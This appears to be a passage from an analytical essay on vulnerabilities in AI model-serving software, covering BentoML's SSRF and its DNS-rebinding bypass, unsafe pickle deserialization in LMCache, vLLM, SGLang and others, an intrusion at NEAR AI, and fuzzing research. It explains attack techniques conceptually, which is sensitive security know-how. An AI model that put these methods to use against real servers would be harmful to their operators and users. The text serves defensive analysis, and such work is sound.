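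BentoML's CVE-2025-54381 allowed server-side request forgery through ordinary prediction endpoints. When a service takes a file or an image, clients can send a web address instead, and BentoML downloads the file. According to the advisory in GCVE's *BentoML SSRF Vulnerability in File Upload Processing* (2025), BentoML did not check addresses sent in web forms, and for JSON requests it checked only that the text looked like a web address. The flaw affected every endpoint with a file input in versions 1.4.0 to 1.4.18, and the attacker needed no login.

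How much the attacker could learn depended on the service. If BentoML fetched a page of credentials and passed it to an image classifier, the classifier would probably fail to read it as an image and the attacker would see only an error. A service that summarises documents might return much of the text. Tenable put the practical severity between 5.3 and 8.6, depending on the network, below the official 9.9.

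BentoML's first fix, in 1.4.19, checked each URL before downloading from it. It refused certain hostnames, looked up the IP address of any other, and rejected addresses reserved for private networks or for the machine itself. Tenable found gaps in this blocklist. At least one cloud provider, Alibaba, runs its metadata service at an address outside the blocked ranges.

More seriously, BentoML looked up the domain name twice, once for the check and again for the download. An attacker who controlled the domain could return a harmless public address the first time and an internal one the second, a technique called DNS rebinding. The usual fix is to connect to the IP address that passed the check.

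Tenable first wrote to BentoML on 31 July 2025, two days after the CVE was published, and tried again on 14 August. BentoML replied on 25 August that it already knew about the problem, and released the full fix, 1.4.22, the next day. The CVE record, MITRE's *BentoML is Vulnerable to an SSRF Attack Through File Upload Processing* (2025), still gives 1.4.19 as the patched version, so a company that relies on it could run 1.4.19, 1.4.20 or 1.4.21 and wrongly believe it was safe.

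The flaw's original finder is unidentified. GitHub issued the CVE, the record lists the discovery as "unknown", and the advisory credits nobody. Nothing links the flaw to huntr. Tenable published the bypass, though BentoML's reply means somebody had noticed it earlier.

### Request forgery reported through huntr

Huntr did receive reports of similar flaws in other model servers. LocalAI, which lets people run models on their own hardware, had an endpoint for installing models that accepted any web address, as well as paths to files on the server itself. According to the record for CVE-2024-6095, MITRE's *SSRF and Partial LFI in /models/apply Endpoint in mudler/localai* (2024), an attacker could read only part of a file, because the contents came back in an error message of limited length. Huntr scored the flaw 5.8, and LocalAI fixed it in version 2.17.

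FastChat, a system for serving chatbots, has a controller that passes requests to worker processes, which run the models. Workers register their addresses with the controller. According to MITRE's *SSRF in POST /worker_generate_stream API endpoint in lm-sys/fastchat* (2024), an attacker could misuse the controller's credentials by combining registration with a request for generated text. Presumably the attacker would register the target's address as a worker's. Huntr scored this flaw, CVE-2024-10044, at 9.3, and the record lists no fixed version.

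Huntr judged the two attacks equally easy, so their scores differ only because of the expected harm. That difference is reasonable if FastChat's controller holds valuable credentials, but on an installation where it holds none, the FastChat flaw might be no worse than LocalAI's.

### Operator's mistake or unsafe default?

TorchServe's maintainers could argue that the management interface is meant to load code, and that this is no more a vulnerability than a database administrator's ability to delete the database. Kroll, which had an incentive to make its findings sound serious, wrote that the lack of authentication and the code execution were "hard to classify as 'vulnerabilities'" because TorchServe was designed that way. Kroll also accepted that checking a password on every request might slow predictions too much. The developers of a general-purpose server cannot know in advance which machines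 should have access, but the operator does. The developers also had a practical reason to open the ports in Docker, because a program that listens only on its container's local address is normally unreachable from outside the container.

This is a good argument when the operator has ignored an accurate warning. But with ShellTorch, operators who followed the installation guide ended up with an open interface that the documentation described as closed. The argument about speed is also weak for the management interface, because operators load models far less often than clients request predictions. TorchServe could have required a password for management alone.

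It was also predictable that developers would expose model servers to the network. As Kroll points out, models need expensive hardware that the rest of an application does not, so the application often runs on another machine and must reach the model server over a network. A developer who can't connect at first may well open every port to get it working. Safe defaults matter most for that developer, who is unlikely to have read the security policy.

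ShellTorch was therefore mainly a case of unsafe defaults. The critical huntr report of April 2024 is less clear-cut, because the maintainers had corrected their examples by then. But Kroll was testing TorchServe in late March, so the gRPC management port was probably still open by default when huntr published the report. Changing the documentation was not enough if operators who followed it could still be exposed. Three months later the maintainers decided to require tokens and switch off registration, which suggests that safer defaults had been feasible.

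BentoML has less of a defence because its flaw was in the prediction endpoints, which clients are supposed to reach. An operator could not have avoided the risk by hiding the management interface. BentoML's documentation also promoted downloading files from web addresses. Demand from developers, which BentoML could reasonably cite, would justify offering the feature as an option with a list of permitted sites, but not enabling it for every service that accepts a file.

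Token authorization, one of the two protections that TorchServe 0.11.1 added, is on by default, but it helps only if operators leave it on. A language-model example in PyTorch's repository sends TorchServe a prediction request with no token, which works only if the operator has turned token authorization off. A beginner who copies the example gets a working server without that protection.

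## Whether inference servers are a distinctive target

Insecure defaults and careless decoding occur in all kinds of web software, so these flaws alone don't make inference servers a distinctive target. The case that they are one has four premises: processes inside the server accept one another's messages without checking them; developers copy code between projects, so the same flaws recur; many servers are reachable without a password; and the machines hold valuable things, such as model weights, credentials, users' requests and graphics processors (GPUs).

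### Trust between a server's own processes

A language model computes numbers for each word in a prompt and uses them again for every later word. Servers store these numbers in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. LMCache, an open-source add-on for vLLM and similar servers, lets several processes share one cache. In its "multiprocess" mode, the cache is a separate server, and the processes that run the model (the workers) send it messages through a library called ZeroMQ.

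A beginner's guide from the project, LMCache (2026), describes one of these exchanges as routine. If the cache does not fit in memory that both sides can read directly, the worker pickles the data and sends it to the cache server, which unpickles it.

Four months later, on 7 October 2026, the security company JFrog disclosed CVE-2026-105192, a flaw in how the cache server reads its messages. According to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026), the connection required no login, and the server unpickled part of a message before checking its type, so a single message could run commands. In the project's official container images, they ran as root, the account with the most permissions. JFrog scored the flaw 9.8 for servers that other machines can reach. LMCache accepts only local connections by default, but the project's own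 example for Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, opened the server on every network interface.

LMCache had no fix on the day of disclosure but has since released one. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), dated 16 October, lists version 0.5.6 as safe. Unlike BentoML's 2024 fix, this version removes the unsafe decoder, replacing pickle with a format limited to approved data types. It also keeps the example deployments on the local machine and no longer runs the containers as root. Because the message format has changed, operators should probably upgrade the workers and the cache server together.

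An internal channel can be hard to keep private. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* covers a vLLM component that unpickled messages from its clients. According to vLLM's documentation, operators should have kept such traffic on a secured network, but the PyTorch code underneath listened on every interface, whatever address vLLM gave it. An operator could therefore have entered a private address and still exposed the channel. PyTorch's developers called this behaviour intentional, so vLLM added a workaround.

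Replacing pickle would not remove every risk either. llama.cpp, an engine for running language models, has an optional server that spreads the work over several machines. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) describes a mistake in its handling of empty arrays that let a client without a login write to memory that should have been off limits. That flaw also scored 9.8. The project released a fix on 24 November 2026, two days before the security company VulnCheck disclosed the flaw.

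Several widely used model servers trust whoever gets inside, but so does other software. The maintainers of Valkey, a general-purpose data store, are narrowing what they count as a vulnerability. Olson, Murphy and Patro (2026) point out in *Keeping up with AI* that a malicious user who can run Valkey's commands can usually delete or change the data anyway. Many model servers are riskier because their internal messages use pickle, which lets anyone who reaches the channel run code straight away.

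### Code copied between projects

In 2024 Oligo Security found that Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building applications on its language models, received messages through a ZeroMQ function that automatically unpickles whatever arrives. Oligo then found nearly the same code in other inference software, again on connections with no authentication. Oligo's *ShadowMQ* names the pattern and describes how each project responded. The table shows where each project stood in November 2025, when Oligo published its findings.

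| Software | Identifier | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with a JSON-based format |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | CVE-2025-23254 | Added signature checks on messages |
| Max Server (Modular) | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with MessagePack, a compact data format |
| SGLang | None | Incomplete fixes |
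| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | None | No fix |

Oligo has good evidence of copying for three of these projects. The vulnerable file in SGLang, a server for large language models, begins with "Adapted from vLLM", and Oligo traced Modular's code to both vLLM and SGLang. The evidence for Meta and NVIDIA is thinner. Oligo's examples of copying start with vLLM, although The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) calls the Llama flaw the root cause of the whole group. Oligo looked at Meta's code first, but that does not mean the other projects copied the pattern from Meta. Some developers may have picked the same convenient function independently, and Oligo complains that documentation rarely warns about it.

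More cases followed in 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-63767* (2026) describes the pattern in ktransformers, whose scheduler accepted pickled messages on every network interface. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* describes it in LMDeploy, which checked the type of each message only after unpickling it. SGLang received three more CVEs for unsafe deserialization. Orca Security's *SGLang LLM Framework RCE Vulnerabilities* reports that two of the flaws let a stranger run code if the operator had exposed certain optional features to the network.

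The same flaws do recur across inference servers, but copying explains only part of this. Copying makes flaws harder to fix because if SGLang's developers copy a file from vLLM, a later fix in vLLM doesn't reach SGLang, and a tool that checks a program's list of installed packages is unlikely to notice the copied file. It also makes flaws easier to find, because anyone who discovers one in vLLM has a good idea of where to look next. But programmers in every field copy code, and neither Oligo nor the later advisories measure whether AI developers do it more.

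### Servers reachable without a password

Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to look for services running any of 15 tools. Their queries used features such as the usual port number, the page title and the headers in a server's replies, and they checked a subset of the matches by hand. On 20 April 2025 they counted 320,102 services.

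The researchers then took 158 endpoints from the tools' documentation and tried them on a sample of services from each category. The samples were large enough for a 5% margin of error at 95% confidence, which requires about 385 services when a category is large. Many services let the researchers list or run models without logging in.

The headline figure is much larger than the number of exposed inference servers. Ollama, a tool for running language models locally, accounts for 155,423 services, or 49%. Another 46% are chat and web interfaces, programming notebooks and pages of developer documentation. vLLM accounts for 6,077, just under 2%, and the study did not look for BentoML, TorchServe or Triton. Some machines are probably counted twice, since people often run Ollama together with the interface Open WebUI. The query for the chat program Jan matched page titles, and could easily have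 picked up unrelated pages because the name is only three letters long.

A reachable service may still require a login. Shriki (2026), in *Off Guard*, reports a scan of roughly 3,000 public installations of LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests on to language models. Nearly one in ten accepted a default key or needed no login, while the rest required a login and did not accept a default key. However, the same research found a LiteLLM flaw that let attackers bypass the login by using a made-up token to open a valid session, and confirmed that it worked on hundreds of public installations.

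Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet by searching for the bytes ZeroMQ sends at the start of a connection. Some clearly belonged to working inference servers, but much other software also uses ZeroMQ, so the total is only an upper limit on how many were inference servers.

There are many open model servers, and enough of them run Ollama to interest attackers. But none of these scans applied the same method to comparable software, such as self-hosted databases, so they cannot show that model servers are open unusually often.

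### What an intruder can reach

On 8 November 2026 an intruder was inside an inference server at NEAR AI, a company that sells private access to language models. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), published the next day, describes how the intruder used a remote code execution flaw in SGLang to take over one server and then moved into the rest of the company's infrastructure.

The intruder downloaded account details for about 100 users of a discontinued chat product, including names, email addresses and some balances. They also retrieved chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older system. Logs exposed two customers' API keys, which authorise programs to use the service. NEAR AI found no sign that the intruder had opened the discontinued product's stored conversations or uploaded files.

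The intruder could also have read users' requests as the server processed them, including requests in the company's confidential mode. Confidential computing runs a program in a protected area of the hardware, so that neither the company operating the machine nor other software on it can read the program's memory. But the inference server has to hold each request in readable form inside that area, because a model cannot answer an encrypted request, and an attacker who runs code in the server can read it too. The 18 agents did not have this protection, because the older system ran outside the confidential environment.

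The breach is good evidence that inference servers give access to valuable data, but most of what the intruder took could have come from any compromised web company. NEAR AI's report mentions no theft of model weights. The company serves open models, so copies of their weights would have been worth little. A company serving a privately trained model would lose more if its weights were stolen. GPUs distinguish inference servers more clearly from ordinary web servers. Oligo cites an earlier campaign, ShadowRay, in which attackers used other people's GPUs to mine cryptocurrency.

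### The case for ordinary flaws in young software

A sceptic could accept much of this and still say that the flaws are old. Web developers were dealing with unsafe deserialization, request forgery and missing passwords long before anyone served a language model. On this view, inference servers are web applications whose developers have put speed and new features ahead of security, and they need the same repairs as any other web application.

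Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) provide the best numbers for that argument in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*. They collected 529 CVEs and similar published flaws from 77 open-source projects used to build or run language-model systems. They classed 98 (18.5%) as specific to such systems and the other 431 as traditional.

The result depends heavily on how a specific flaw is defined. A flaw counted as specific if it arose from something characteristic of language-model systems, such as a model file, a prompt template, a training dataset or the model's output. The largest group, with 54 flaws, came from mishandling those files and data, most often through unsafe deserialization while loading a model. Someone who regards unsafe deserialization as a traditional flaw wherever it occurs would reclassify many of these as traditional. Reclassifying all 54 would leave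 44 specific flaws, or 8.3%.

The same rule could also understate the specific share. BentoML's unpickling of requests would probably count as traditional because no model file is involved, though the mistake is the same as unpickling a malicious model. Pickled messages between workers would probably count as traditional too, even where the server uses them to split a model across GPUs. Two researchers labelled the flaws independently and, after some training, reached an agreement score of 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They therefore applied the categories consistently, but the categories themselves could still be the wrong ones.

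The study also covers few flaws in inference servers, with 28 of its 529 in the categories for serving models and running inference. Serving projects averaged 2.3 flaws each, compared with 10 for applications and their front ends. Either serving software has fewer flaws or fewer people have looked for them.

*Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes GRIEF, a tool that looks for flaws an ordinary web test would miss. Such a test typically sends one request and checks the reply. GRIEF sends timed sequences of overlapping requests, then changes the timing, cancels some requests or combines sequences, and checks for crashes, delays and altered answers. Language models can give slightly different answers for harmless reasons, so GRIEF replays anything suspicious and dismisses a difference if the model had assigned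 the two differing words almost equal probabilities.

In eight-hour runs on vLLM and SGLang with a small model, GRIEF found 15 potential flaws. Developers confirmed 10, and two received CVEs. The most worrying flaws caused the server to reuse cached numbers from one request while answering another, so a user could receive a value from somebody else's request. In vLLM, one kind of valid request made other users wait 1,361 times as long for their first word, then stalled their requests completely. In SGLang, a mixture of individually acceptable requests crashed the server some time later, after the logs had shown normal replies.

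These findings are better evidence than the pickle flaws that inference servers are a distinctive target. The KV cache and the way these servers batch requests are particular to running language models, although databases also have trouble keeping simultaneous users apart. The attacker needs only ordinary access and well-formed requests. But the examples result in wrong answers, leaked fragments and lost service, and none gives control of the machine. A TorchServe installation that labels photographs has no KV cache, so the cache flaws would not apply to it.

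### Severity and recorded attacks

CVE-2024-2912, the BentoML flaw that let a request choose the pickle decoder, has the maximum CVSS score of 10.0. GCVE shows an EPSS score of only 1.5% for it, which is the estimated chance that an attempt to exploit it will be observed within 30 days. That is still higher than the scores of about 72% of all CVEs. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-10813* (2026) gives an EPSS score of 0.07% for a minor LMCache flaw, even though a public exploit exists.

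A probability of 1.5% a month is not negligible. If it stayed constant and each month were independent, the chance of an observed attempt within a year would be about 17%. EPSS covers attempts anywhere in the world, so it does not give the risk to a particular BentoML server, which is higher if the server is unpatched and on the open internet than if it is behind a firewall.

There is no public record of an attack using CVE-2024-2912. In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation, but noted that a demonstration of the exploit existed, that attackers could automate it, and that success would give them total control.

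Attackers have exploited Ray, which people use to spread Python and machine-learning work over many machines and to serve models. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) reports that CISA confirmed attacks on CVE-2025-62593 in August 2026 and gave federal agencies three days to fix it. The attack begins when a developer running Ray visits a malicious website, which uses DNS rebinding to reach Ray through the developer's browser. Accepting only local connections, the default that protected many LMCache users, would not have prevented this attack.

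The NEAR AI breach is a second confirmed case, this time on an inference server. Two cases are too few to establish a rate of attack, and JFrog's advisory on LMCache gives operators no way to tell whether someone has already broken in.

### What bounty reports cannot show

Huntr's high rewards for critical flaws gave researchers more reason to look for remote code execution than for the slowdowns and mixed-up answers that GRIEF found. Unsafe unpickling is also easy to search for, because a researcher can look for the function's name and then check whether outside data reaches it. The many pickle reports may therefore reflect how easy the flaw is to spot as well as how common it is.

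This affects the academic studies too. Of the 529 flaws that Wang and colleagues analyzed, 348 came from huntr. They seem to have credited huntr with flaws that also appeared elsewhere, so its share of the original discoveries may be smaller. Even so, their comparison of serving software with front ends partly measures where bounty hunters spent their time.

Report counts can also rise without the software getting worse. Valkey published five security advisories in its first 21 months and seven in the first eight months of 2026. Olson and colleagues attribute the increase to AI models that search code cheaply. Three researchers independently reported the same Valkey bug within two weeks. Many reports also remain unproven. The day before JFrog disclosed the LMCache flaw, one GitHub account filed six more security reports against LMCache, and the maintainers had not confirmed any of them when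 The Hacker News covered them.

Bounty reports also do not show which flaws attackers will use. NEAR AI reported the SGLang flaw to the project after the break-in, which suggests the intruder found it before the maintainers knew about it.
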